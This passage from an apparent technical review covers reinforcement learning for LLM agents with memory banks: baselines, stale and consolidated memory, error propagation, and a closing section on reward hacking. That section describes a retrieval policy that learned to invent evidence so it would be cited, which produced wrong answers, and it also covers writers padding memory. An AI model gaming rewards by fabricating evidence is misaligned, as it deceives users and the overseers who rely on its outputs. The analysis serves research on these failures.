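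Attempts made without memory help protect the agent against losing the memory bank. They give it no practice at reading the same advice in different words, so they may do little to reduce its dependence on the wording. Feng and colleagues did not test Complementary RL.

### Why one baseline for both kinds of attempt fails

Muhtar and colleagues gave memory to only some of the eight attempts in each GRPO group. Training collapsed when they used one average reward as the baseline for all eight, and became stable when they used separate averages for attempts with and without memory.

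Suppose that the four attempts with memory score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the four without score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The pooled average is 0.5. The separate averages are 0.75 with memory and 0.25 without. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Reward | Pooled baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, each of three successes | 1 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
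| With memory, one failure | 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Without memory, each of three failures | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Without memory, one success | 1 | +0.50 | +0.75 |

The only success without memory is the most informative attempt in its half because it shows how to do the task unaided. Separate baselines give it three times the advantage of a success with memory, while the pooled baseline gives both the same advantage.

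Compared with separate baselines, pooling also raises the advantage of every attempt with memory by 0.25 and lowers that of every attempt without memory by 0.25. This shift reflects how much memory helped, not how well the policy acted on the prompt it had. The pooled advantages sum to +1 for attempts with memory and −1 for those without, while both sums are zero under separate baselines.

Muhtar and colleagues say that the pooled estimates are biased, which is true of them as estimates of how good an attempt was for its prompt. But an offset shared by every attempt from one prompt should not change the average direction of the weight update, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so pushing them all equally has no net effect. With only four attempts per prompt, the offset does not cancel exactly, and clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the policy,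 can add further distortion. This noise is a more likely cause of the collapse than a consistent error in the update's direction, although the experiment doesn't separate the two.

*One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) describes the same weakness outside memory training, in groups whose attempts follow different strategies. GRPO gives equal advantages to equal rewards there, regardless of how well the rest of each attempt's subgroup did. Mixed groups do not always collapse, however. Fan and colleagues train successfully with attempts guided by eight different skills in one group, perhaps because those prompts differ less than prompts with and without advice.

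With separate baselines, every advantage is zero if all four attempts with memory succeed and all four without it fail, even though memory made the biggest difference in that case.

The writer can still learn from it, because its reward is the plain success rate of the attempts its entry guided. Muhtar and colleagues also tried rewarding the writer for the improvement over the memory-free attempts. This consistently did worse, although it seems like a better measure of whether an entry helped. They give no reason, but the difference between two averages of four attempts is very noisy. If the true success rate is 50% in both halves, its standard deviation is about 0.35.

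### Late feedback and popular entries

The policy learns from attempts it has just made, but the writer's reward may come much later, because an entry earns none until the retriever selects it. An entry written at step 10 might first be used in an attempt at step 60. By then the writer's weights have changed, so the entry is now off-policy data, and the policy reading it has changed too.

A standard correction weights each token (a word or part of a word) by the ratio of its probability under the current writer to its probability under the writer that produced it. Old data can make these ratios extreme. Muhtar and colleagues use a training objective called CISPO, which keeps every token but holds its weight between 0.9 and 1.1. A token that has become three times as likely should have a weight of 3, but it gets 1.1. The limit prevents very large updates but removes most of the correction,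 and the resulting bias is largest for the oldest entries.

Meanwhile, other entries come back too often. Many attempts run in parallel on tasks with identical descriptions, so the retriever keeps returning the same entry and the writer trains on it again and again. The developers' first remedy, retrieval diversification, draws a larger pool of candidates and ranks them by:

```
s(m) = s_rank(m) − λ × log(1 + c(m)) − recent(m)
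```

Here s_rank(m) is the relevance score of entry m, c(m) is the number of times the retriever has returned it, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is 1 if the retriever returned the entry recently and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.1, an entry with relevance 0.9 and 99 past retrievals scores 0.9 − 0.46 = 0.44. An entry with relevance 0.7 and 3 past retrievals scores 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56 and moves ahead of the first entry.

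Their second remedy leaves retrieval alone and multiplies the writer's advantage for each entry by a weight:

```
w(m) = 0                           if t − t_last < δ
w(m) = (1 + c_train(m))^(−α)       otherwise
```

Here t is the current training step, and t_last is the step at which the writer last trained on entry m. If fewer than δ (delta) steps have passed since then, the entry has no effect on the update. After that, its weight depends on c_train(m), the number of times the writer has trained on it. With α = 0.5, an entry counts half as much as an unused one after 3 uses and a third as much after 8.

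Count-based reweighting affects only the writer, but diversification also affects the policy, which sometimes gets a less relevant entry so that the writer can have more varied training data. Diversification can also lengthen the delay, since an entry with few retrievals may have been in the bank for a long time. Muhtar and colleagues present both remedies as necessary for stability, but they don't compare training with and without each one.

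They also addressed repetition by letting the policy query the bank during a task. The policy describes its situation and what it is stuck on, and the writer adapts the retrieved entry before returning it. This produced more varied queries and faster learning in MiniHack Room.

To deal with stale memory, Muhtar and colleagues also had the policy accept, refine or reject each entry based on its own success rate on the task. They added the policy's decision to the writer's reward. Success rates rose, mainly early in training. But every attempt had to wait for the policy's decision, so they left this step out of their main experiments.

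### One model or two?

In early versions of Complementary RL, one set of weights served as both the policy and the memory writer. Muhtar and colleagues could not make training stable, despite extensive tuning. They suspected that the two objectives were pulling the weights in conflicting directions. Using separate models solved the problem.

Fan and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. Their system also collapsed at first, but they kept a single model and traced the trouble to noisy evaluation of skills. In each training iteration the model writes eight candidate skills from one attempt. It then tries each skill once on the same four tasks, and the average result becomes the skill's reward. If skill a has a higher true success rate than skill b, the chance that the test ranks them correctly is roughly:

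```
P(correct order) ≈ Φ( (p_a − p_b) / σ )

where  σ² = [ p_a(1 − p_a) + p_b(1 − p_b) ] / K
```

The true success rates are p_a and p_b, K is the number of tasks, and Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardised gap into a probability. With four tasks and true rates of 60% and 50%, σ is 0.35 and the chance is about 61%. If the rates are 52% and 50%, the chance falls to about 52%.

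A skill with a few garbled characters may work almost as well as a clean one, so it will often earn the higher reward by chance. Training then makes garbled characters more common in later skills. The model's output becomes steadily more random, and the disorder spreads to the policy because the same weights also choose actions. Fan and colleagues kept training stable by giving zero reward to any skill containing abnormal characters and, in ALFWorld, also penalising randomness in the writer's output.

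Another of their results is evidence against a strong conflict between the roles. Training the shared model only to write skills raised its success rate when acting without skills from 45.5% to 53.7%. If learning to write skills had changed the weights in ways that hurt acting, the rate should have fallen.

But Evolving-RL avoids one of the difficulties in Complementary RL. It writes new skills in every training iteration and tests them immediately, so its writer's training doesn't depend on late feedback about old entries in a persistent bank. Its success shows that one model can learn both roles under those conditions, but not what went wrong for Muhtar and colleagues, whose shared model also received feedback late. Neither group reports measuring whether the two gradients conflicted.

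*Learning to Remember* (2026) also trains one model to write memories and answer questions, but calculates advantages separately for each role. It compares each memory-writing session with all the others in the same update. It compares an answer only with other answers to the same question, each based on a different memory bank, so that an answer does not get a high advantage just because its question was easy.

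### Exploring with memory and working without it

Memory can lead an agent to solutions it would never find alone, but ordinary training reinforces those solutions only for prompts that contain the memory. Liu, Kim and colleagues try to transfer those solutions to the policy itself in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026). In their system, EMPO2, the same model acts and writes a one-sentence tip after each attempt. Tips persist during training, and the oldest are dropped when the store is full. Training rewards only the acting, so the model's tip-writing changes as a by-product.

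For each training iteration, the algorithm randomly decides whether all attempts will use tips, so attempts with and without tips never share a baseline. If the attempts used tips, the algorithm then randomly chooses whether to train the policy with the tips still in the prompts, or to delete them and train the policy to take the same successful actions without them.

One task in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, is to turn on a red light bulb. The instructions begin with "focus on the red light bulb", and an agent without tips tries this in a hallway that has no bulb, which ends the attempt. With a tip recording that failure, the agent goes to the workshop to look for a bulb. Deleting the tip before the update teaches the policy to go to the workshop without it.

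EMPO2 averaged 75.9 on ScienceWorld when tested without memory, while the same model trained with GRPO averaged 33.2. Scores run from −100 to 100. On WebShop, EMPO2 completed 76.9% of tasks and GRPO completed 66.1%. GiGPO, a newer method, reached 75.2% without tips, and the difference between it and EMPO2 is within the spread between runs. EMPO2 also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so its gains over GRPO do not come from memory alone. On two ScienceWorld tasks, leaving out either kind of update on attempts with tips made learning worse.

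Training on deleted tips was itself unstable. Some actions were very unlikely without the tip, and these produced huge updates until the calculations broke down. Liu and colleagues fixed this by skipping any token whose probability without the tip fell below a threshold. However, the skipped tokens are often the ones for which the policy most needed the tip.

*SE-Bench* (2026) tried a similar approach, and its model scored zero. The model had programming documentation during its attempts, but the documentation was removed for the reinforcement-learning update. Supervised training on the model's own outputs, also with the documentation removed from the prompt, did work. *SE-Bench* traced the failure to training on attempts with negative advantages and to clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Clipping is a particular obstacle when an action depends on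 a hint. If each update can raise a probability by at most about 30% of its current value, as in EMPO2's ScienceWorld settings, going from 2% to 80% takes at least 15 updates. EMPO2 may have fared better because learning a tip about where to look requires a smaller change than learning an unfamiliar programming library.

Muhtar and colleagues tried the supervised approach, which they call self-distillation. They selected attempts with memory that scored above the average of the memory-free attempts, deleted everything from the memory bank, and trained the policy to reproduce the rest. In MiniHack Room, this improved on the standard system at first, but performance collapsed later in training. They suggest that the settings may have been poor, or that they should have applied the method at intervals instead of at every step, but they tested neither idea.

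*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when it repeatedly trained experience into a model's weights. Experience that preserved the details of particular attempts helped in the first round, but further rounds left the model worse than when it started. General principles gave more lasting gains. Something similar may have happened in MiniHack Room, even though Complementary RL's writer is meant to produce general advice. Deleting a retrieved hint from the prompt can remove the only visible reason for an action. If the deleted hint said that a trap lay to the north, the policy learns to turn east without that information, and it may do the same in rooms without the trap.

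### How far ahead the writer's reward should look

Complementary RL rewards an entry for the attempts it guides directly, not for its effect on later versions of the bank. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a short reward horizon with a longer one. Its system, MemoPilot, trains a writer that revises a memory of up to 512 tokens after each game against an opponent. A frozen model reads the memory and plays the next game. The memory starts empty for each new series of games.

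One version rewarded each memory revision by the total result of the later games in the series, and training often collapsed partway through. Training was much steadier when the reward depended only on the next game. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker, the player won an average of 2.03 chips per game with next-game rewards and 0.61 with cumulative rewards. Without memory, it lost an average of 1.36.

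Cai and colleagues attribute the collapse to chance events in later games, which make it hard to tell what a revision contributed and push the writer towards generic advice. The luck of the cards can't fully explain the collapse, because their standard training procedure deals the same cards to every series in a comparison group. Later results also depend on later revisions and on randomness in each player's choices.

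The player's weights never changed, so this instability arose with only one learner. A learning player would make distant rewards even harder to interpret, since the results would also reflect the player's improvement. But next-game rewards give a revision no credit for information that becomes useful only later.

The trained writer could also be too slow to update its memory. It gathers evidence over several games to avoid overreacting to one bad result, so its memory becomes outdated when the opponent changes. Average winnings fell from 2.03 against a constant opponent to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games, and to 1.21 when it changed every two.

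## How do an agent's own edits make its memory worse?

In Cai and colleagues' poker experiments, the memory went out of date because the opponent changed. A memory bank can also get worse while the tasks stay the same. The agent may copy a mistake from a stored attempt, store the new attempt, and copy the mistake again later. Or the writer may rewrite correct records until the details that made them useful are gone. The main experiments on these two problems froze the models' weights and carried the memory bank over from task to task, so they show what edits can do without any training.

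### Copying stored mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next few seconds, and succeeds if the average error is below a set limit. CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic. Each record in their memory banks pairs a past task with the agent's output, and the retriever selects one to four records as examples for each new task.

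All three agents started with 100 to 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for adding to the bank. The fixed rule added nothing, and the add-all rule stored every attempt. The coarse rule stored attempts that a language model judged successful, and the strict rule stored those that matched the known correct answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

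| Rule for adding | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bank | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add all | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Coarse | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Strict | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything (add-all) gave the worst result for every agent, though only by a small margin for CIC-IoT Agent. EHRAgent did worse with 2,411 records than with its original 100. The coarse rule more than doubled EHRAgent's add-all score, but AgentDriver still did worse with that rule than with the fixed bank. AgentDriver's judge had lenient instructions. It could accept any path that headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, even if the path exceeded the error limit. The strict rule needs the correct answer to every task, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have, so the strict results show what a nearly perfect judge could achieve.

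Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the retrieved output too. That correlation doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a better test, they ran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately under every rule for adding records. Under the add-all and coarse rules, the gap between the normal and corrected versions then grew as the agent worked through more tasks, as would happen if errors were spreading from old records to new ones, which they call error propagation.

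An invented example shows how far the feedback can go. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks after reading a correct record and on 80% after reading a wrong one. If w is the share of records that are wrong, then:

```
failure rate = 0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w
```

With a fully correct memory bank, the agent fails on 20% of tasks. If it stores every attempt, those failures enter the bank and cause more failures, until the failure rate and the share of wrong records both reach 50%. If a judge instead accepts every correct attempt and only a quarter of the wrong ones, the bank settles at about 7.5% wrong records, and the agent fails on 24.5% of tasks. Even an imperfect judge helps a lot here, because each mistake it blocks would have led to others.

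The filter is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own attempts, and found that wrong attempts received inflated grades. A retriever that ranks records by grade will then return these overrated records more often. Ranking by similarity alone doesn't remove the problem if the agent can see the grades, because a record's influence depends on two things:

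```
influence = chance of being retrieved × trust given to its grade
```

If the agent gives a record marked correct twice as much weight as one marked wrong, mistakenly marking a record correct doubles its influence without changing how often the retriever picks it. More capable judges did not reliably fix this, because their errors overlapped with the agent's. The damage was limited on BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. The agent scored 54.0% with self-graded memory, compared with 52.4% without memory and 56.9% after a separate check had lowered suspicious grades.

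### What deletion can repair

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. Periodic deletion removes records the retriever has rarely used recently (for EHRAgent, not once in 200 tasks). History-based deletion removes records the retriever has used at least five times, with poor results on average. The table gives each agent's score, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Judge and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
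|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Strict, periodic | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Strict, history-based | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Strict, combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Coarse, history-based | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |

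Most records were unnecessary: with the strict judge, periodic deletion removed 60% to 83% of them and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. History-based deletion raised all three scores with the strict judge but lowered two of them with the coarse judge, including a drop of 7.6 points for CIC-IoT Agent. With history-based deletion, a poor judge harms the memory both by admitting bad records and by causing good ones to be deleted.

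The paper's formula for combined deletion removes a record only if it meets both conditions. That should remove fewer records than either rule alone, yet combined deletion left the smallest memory bank for every agent. In the experiments, it probably removed records that met either condition.

A record's accuracy is only a rough guide to how well it works as an example. Some of the deleted records were correct and looked relevant to new tasks, but the agent's output ended up quite unlike theirs, so they gave it little guidance. Under strict addition, AgentDriver eventually did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones.

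Deleting a faulty rule may not remove its influence either. Suppose the rule "always open the fridge first" shapes twenty attempts before the writer deletes it. The records of those attempts still show the agent opening the fridge first, and a writer looking for patterns in them may infer the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

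One study ran three frozen models through ten rounds of memory updates on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. On average, agents that retrieved stored rules succeeded on 49.0% of new tasks, and agents that retrieved raw episodes succeeded on 53.5%. The best design succeeded on 59.9%. It stored only raw episodes and past results, wrote new guidance for a task when that seemed likely to help, and discarded the guidance afterwards. In four direct comparisons, storing the guidance for later tasks lowered success by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

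These comparisons show that keeping the rules was harmful, but they don't show how much of the harm came from error reproduction. The evidence for error reproduction is a statistical association between suspect rules and later rules derived from attempts the suspect rules had influenced. On average, stored rules still helped, since an agent without memory succeeded on only 40.6% of tasks.

### Rewriting correct evidence

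A 2026 study of repeated consolidation found that a memory can deteriorate even when every record behind it is correct, whereas error propagation requires an initial mistake. The study's main test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The model receives pairs of coloured input and output grids and writes a program that turns each input into its output. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as taking the largest, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring.

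The researchers gave a writer the correct solutions to 19 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. When the writer consolidated all the solutions in one pass, GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the problems with the resulting memory. When the writer received the solutions in a stream and updated the memory as it went, GPT-5.4 solved only 10. The abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but this appears to be the success rate, since 10 out of 19 is 53% and the body of the study puts the loss at about 46%.

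Across ten repeated runs, one-pass memory still outperformed streamed memory, averaging 70.0% against 55.8%, but the gap shrank from 42 points to 14. The starting score of 100% was also inflated, because the researchers had picked problems that GPT-5.4 happened to solve.

A larger test gives a fairer baseline. It used the 33 problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

| Memory | Average success | Problems solved at least once in ten runs |
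|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 pass through the stream | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

If the original 19 problems had all been in this set and reliably solvable, the average without memory would have been at least 79%. The first pass barely changed the average, but it changed which problems the model could solve. After it, the model never solved 11 of them and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The next nine passes lowered the average by another 17 points. This drop is the study's clearest evidence that repeated rewriting does harm, because the problems and their correct solutions did not change.

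Seven published memory systems also declined on WebShop. After 400 steps with GPT-5.4-mini, each scored between 6.4 and 21.1 points below its own best score. With Claude Sonnet 5, the drops ranged from 0 to 7.6 points. Measuring from the best score exaggerates the decline somewhat, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

One possible explanation is that these systems use clumsy procedures and a capable agent would manage its memory better. To test this, the researchers gave four models full control over their memory in a coding environment, where they could inspect, revise and delete entries. The scores are percentages of 50 puzzles.

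| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, GLM 5.2 finished level with its own, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 finished below theirs. (The study's text lists only GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as falling to or below their scores without memory, but its table shows that GPT-5.5 did too.) Each puzzle is worth 2 points, so small differences mean little.

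Long prompts are not the explanation. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### How a lesson goes wrong

When an agent rewrites its memory, it can keep a piece of advice but drop the condition that made it correct. In one type of ALFWorld task, the agent must examine an object under a desk lamp. Early in one run, the memory included advice to take the object to the lamp in tasks of that type. GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times, each time adding lessons from six more attempts. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries included the advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved the lamp.

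Other useful advice had disappeared, including the tip that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. A small reader, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 35 of the 48 tasks with the memory from stage 20 but only 15 with the final version, the same as without memory. The largest reader, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 41 tasks with the memory before any rewriting, 22 with the final version and 19 without memory.

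An entry's score may not reveal such a change. In another ALFWorld run, one entry began as specific advice about examining one object with another. Later edits turned it into a general planning tip, and then into advice to prefer actions that advance the current goal. Meanwhile, its votes rose from 28 to 99, because the system counted edits as votes and never reset the total when the content changed.

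On WebShop, one of the eight stored workflows lacked a clear stopping condition. It had the agent keep moving to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, but didn't define "suitable". Removing that workflow raised GPT-5.4-mini's successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and cut its page turns from 421 to 181. GPT-5-mini's successful purchases rose from 18 to 23. Each figure comes from one run, but the drop in page turns fits well with the explanation that the agent didn't know when to stop.

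*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found a similar problem. Broad lessons often helped with the task they came from but harmed related or earlier tasks. Narrowing their stated scope repaired many of these lessons.

Misgrouping happens when the writer combines episodes that need different lessons. In one run, GPT-5.4 saw the 19 puzzles ten times, covering all six ways of selecting objects, and ended with a single memory entry, which described how to find a frame, keep the objects inside it and hollow them out. GPT-5.4 then faced a new puzzle that only required erasing everything of one colour. It got all ten test grids right without memory, but with the entry in its prompt it looked for a frame, applied the stored procedure and got none right.

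The model could tell the puzzle types apart when it had time. An agent free to keep raw episodes stored examples of all six types, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. A writer that must produce a lesson from every eight puzzles has to group them long before that.

A narrow stream of tasks causes overfitting. When the researchers kept supplying puzzles from one family, the memory still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because the writer had recorded surface features of the examples instead of the method they shared. Broad and narrow streams therefore need opposite corrections, and telling the writer to always make lessons more abstract, or always more specific, will make one of the two problems worse.

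### Which part of consolidation does the damage?

The researchers separated three possible causes. A summary may lose information when the writer first makes it. Earlier summaries may bias how the writer interprets new evidence. Repeatedly editing an entry in place may gradually degrade it. They ran the same stream under different restrictions, updating the memory after every puzzle, and measured GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps.

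| What the writer could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

The study's table only partly supports its claims that rewriting in place is the most damaging step and that forbidding it recovers most of the gap to raw episodes. Forbidding edits alone recovered 6.8 points of the 33.4-point gap, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Forbidding edits but allowing deletion recovered 20.8 points. Hiding the old entries recovered 26.8, so the influence of earlier summaries seems to matter at least as much as the editing itself.

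Hiding old entries from the writer isn't practical, because it can't avoid duplicating what it can't see. With eight puzzles per update, the version that hid old entries stored nearly five times as many as the version that showed them, and eventually overflowed the prompt. It also scored slightly lower at the points where both could be measured. Earlier summaries apparently help the writer place new material, but they do the most harm when it updates very often.

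Mistakes that get into a summary also tend to survive later updates. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false details in the memory of an agent that answers questions about long conversations that include images. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false details remained, and 97% of the agent's wrong answers cited the altered record.

### The case for keeping raw episodes

With raw solutions in memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 76.6% over ten runs (last row of the table), about double its 38.6% average without memory. This gain did not fade as the stream went on. Raw records described in ordinary language instead of code reached 70.4%.

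The study also let agents choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate each episode. They mostly kept the raw episodes, and in the main experiment they solved about twice as many puzzles as agents that had to consolidate at every step. In ten repeated runs, agents that could choose scored higher after 400 steps when they updated memory after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower when they updated it after every eight puzzles (39.8% against 47.8%) or every thirty-two (55.4% against 59.0%). The evidence that agents choose well is therefore weaker than the evidence from the direct comparison with raw solutions.

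On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with a log of past attempts, and 57% to 75% with three systems that consolidate memory by merging and rewriting lessons from many attempts. Another model had already summarised each attempt in the log, so the result is evidence against this kind of consolidation, but not against summarising a single attempt once.

Keeping raw episodes does not stop an agent from copying its past mistakes. The puzzle solutions in the consolidation study were all correct, whereas the add-all rule in Xiong and colleagues' experiments stored unchecked attempts and gave the worst results of the four rules. *Hippo* (2026) also found that an agent that accumulates experience without consolidating it can eventually score lower than it would with no memory. To benefit from raw episodes, an agent needs some way to exclude bad attempts, or at least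 to mark them as failures.

Consolidation can also work. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) tested a small model on using software tools, with and without distilled lessons. The lessons corrected 17 failures and introduced 2. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives a single illustrative case, an ALFWorld run in which a lesson about the desk lamp became more general because tasks with different objects confirmed it, while details of individual episodes faded. In the run with GPT-5-nano, by contrast, the advice spread to tasks where the lamp was no use.

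A compromise is to store lessons together with the episodes behind them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) does this, so an agent can look up the original attempt when a lesson seems doubtful. But storing the episode doesn't verify the lesson, and the original explanation of why an attempt failed may be wrong.

### How the errors could reach the weights

None of these experiments trained the policy on attempts that its memory had shaped. The effect of such training has to be inferred, and it depends largely on the reward.

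Suppose an agent reads a faulty record and attempts a task four times, copying the record's wrong answer twice and finding the right answer twice. If the reward is accurate, training makes copying less likely. But if a judge accepts the wrong answer because it is familiar and rejects the right one because it is not, training makes the wrong answer more likely. If the memory writer also stores the rewarded attempts, the memory bank and the weights reinforce each other's errors. Experiments with frozen models may therefore overstate the damage from faulty records when rewards are accurate and understate it when they are not.

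Training has more trouble correcting an entry that has lost its condition. In tasks that need the desk lamp, switching it on leads to success and earns a positive advantage. In other tasks, the faulty entry may cause all four attempts to switch it on. The successful attempts then make that action more likely and the failed ones make it less likely by the same total amount, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Training therefore reinforces the action in tasks that need it but does little to discourage it elsewhere. Attempts made without the entry could help correct this, if some of them leave the lamp off and the algorithm compares them with the others.

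Muhtar and colleagues' experiment with a frozen writer showed that bad advice can keep affecting an agent after the memory bank is gone. Once a habit is in the weights, new raw episodes will contain it even when the agent reads no memory. A writer that checks a doubtful rule against those episodes will find many examples of the agent following it.

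## Can the part that writes or selects memories learn to game the reward?

A frozen writer can store bad entries by mistake, but it isn't rewarded for doing so. Training the writer or the retriever makes high-scoring entries more common, even if they aren't useful. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward in ways that defeat its purpose. *MemCoRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example.

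### Evidence invented to earn citations

MemCoRL trains two language models to answer questions about long texts and conversations. The retrieval policy reads the conversation and the question and writes a short statement of the relevant evidence. The answer policy reads that statement and the question, answers, and marks whether it used the evidence. The retrieval policy is partly a writer, because it composes text instead of picking existing entries. A retriever that only picks entries could game a reward by choosing misleading ones, but it couldn't make anything up.

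In the first stage of training, the answer policy is frozen. The retrieval policy receives a reward of 1 if the answer policy cites its evidence and 0 otherwise, on the assumption that useful evidence will be used. The average reward rose early in training and levelled off near its maximum. When Liu and colleagues kept training on this reward alone, the retrieval policy began to invent evidence, which the answer policy cited and used to give wrong answers.

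Suppose a user asks which city her sister moved to, and the conversation mentions the move but not the city. An honest statement, "The sister moved in spring; no city mentioned", gives the answer policy little to cite. A fabricated one, "The sister moved to Lyon", gives it a complete answer, so the policy cites it.

GRPO may have made this worse. MemCoRL compares four pieces of evidence for each question. If the answer policy cites all four, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. If it cites three, the advantages are +0.58 for each cited piece and −1.73 for the other. Late in training, most of the remaining signal therefore discourages the kinds of evidence that sometimes go uncited, which probably include cautious, accurate statements.

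SAGE's guarantee about mistaken feedback holds only if the reader's judgement stays accurate for every memory the writer might produce. MemCoRL's citation reward did not meet this condition, because the frozen answer policy could not distinguish invented evidence from real evidence.

### The repair

Once the citation reward had levelled off, Liu and colleagues added a correctness reward. A separate language model compares the answer with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0, and the retrieval policy then earns:

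```
reward = 0.6 × cited + 0.4 × correct
```

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cited | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Evidence not cited | 0.4 | 0 |

Misleading evidence that gets cited earns a reward of 0.6, more than the 0.4 for uncited evidence followed by a correct answer. In a group with one attempt of each of the four kinds, GRPO would slightly reinforce the misleading evidence (+0.28) and discourage the uncited evidence by the same amount.

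The timing of the change reduces this problem. Suppose the answer policy makes four attempts, cites all four pieces of evidence in each, and gets two answers right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6. The citation part of the reward is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if only correctness were rewarded.

To test the repair, Liu and colleagues continued training with and without the correctness reward after the first round. The version with the reward answered more accurately on LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations, and they conclude that the reward solved the reward hacking. But the comparison measures only accuracy, which the correctness reward could improve without stopping the retrieval policy from making up evidence. A policy that guesses the right answer and presents it as a fact from the conversation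 still gets the full reward. Liu and colleagues do not report how often either version made up evidence.

MemCoRL also has no persistent memory bank. The retrieval policy writes new evidence for each question, so an invented statement disappears once the answer policy has used it, but the tendency to invent statements remains in the retrieval policy's weights. If a memory writer with the same tendency stored its invented statements, later tasks could retrieve them, and each new citation would earn more reward. That would probably be worse, but the experiment does not test it.

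### Storing everything

A memory writer that earns reward only for facts the agent can later recall has no reason to leave anything out, because it doesn't know which questions will come up and unnecessary entries don't reduce its reward. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the writer would therefore store too much, and guards against this with a penalty for memory growth and with questions about things the writer should not have stored. No version was trained without these safeguards, so the results don't show whether the writer would have stored too much without them. *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes a length penalty against wordy entries. Response lengths stayed stable in training, but this doesn't show what would happen without the penalty.

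*Mem-α*, which trains only the memory writer, provides partial evidence on whether a writer can game its reward. When the writer was trained without the reward for compact memory, the memory for BookSum, a collection of book summaries, grew from about 2,200 tokens to 4,500. The length hardly changed on the other datasets. The extra text may have been useful, though, since a summary of a book can draw on almost any detail.

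The other comparison comes from *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trains a writer while the answer model stays frozen and memory accumulates over the sessions of a conversation. One version earns reward only when the answer model gets questions right. The other also earns reward for information that is relevant to the conversation and not already in memory. The version rewarded only for correct answers built larger memory banks, though it was still far from storing everything.

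The retriever limits how well this shortcut works. If it returns five entries from a bank of six, padding does little harm, but in a bank of six thousand, near-duplicates and trivia can push the right entry out of the top five, and recall falls. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest when the training conversations are short, and a writer trained on them could keep padding in longer ones, where it lowers recall.

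### Storing answers instead of evidence

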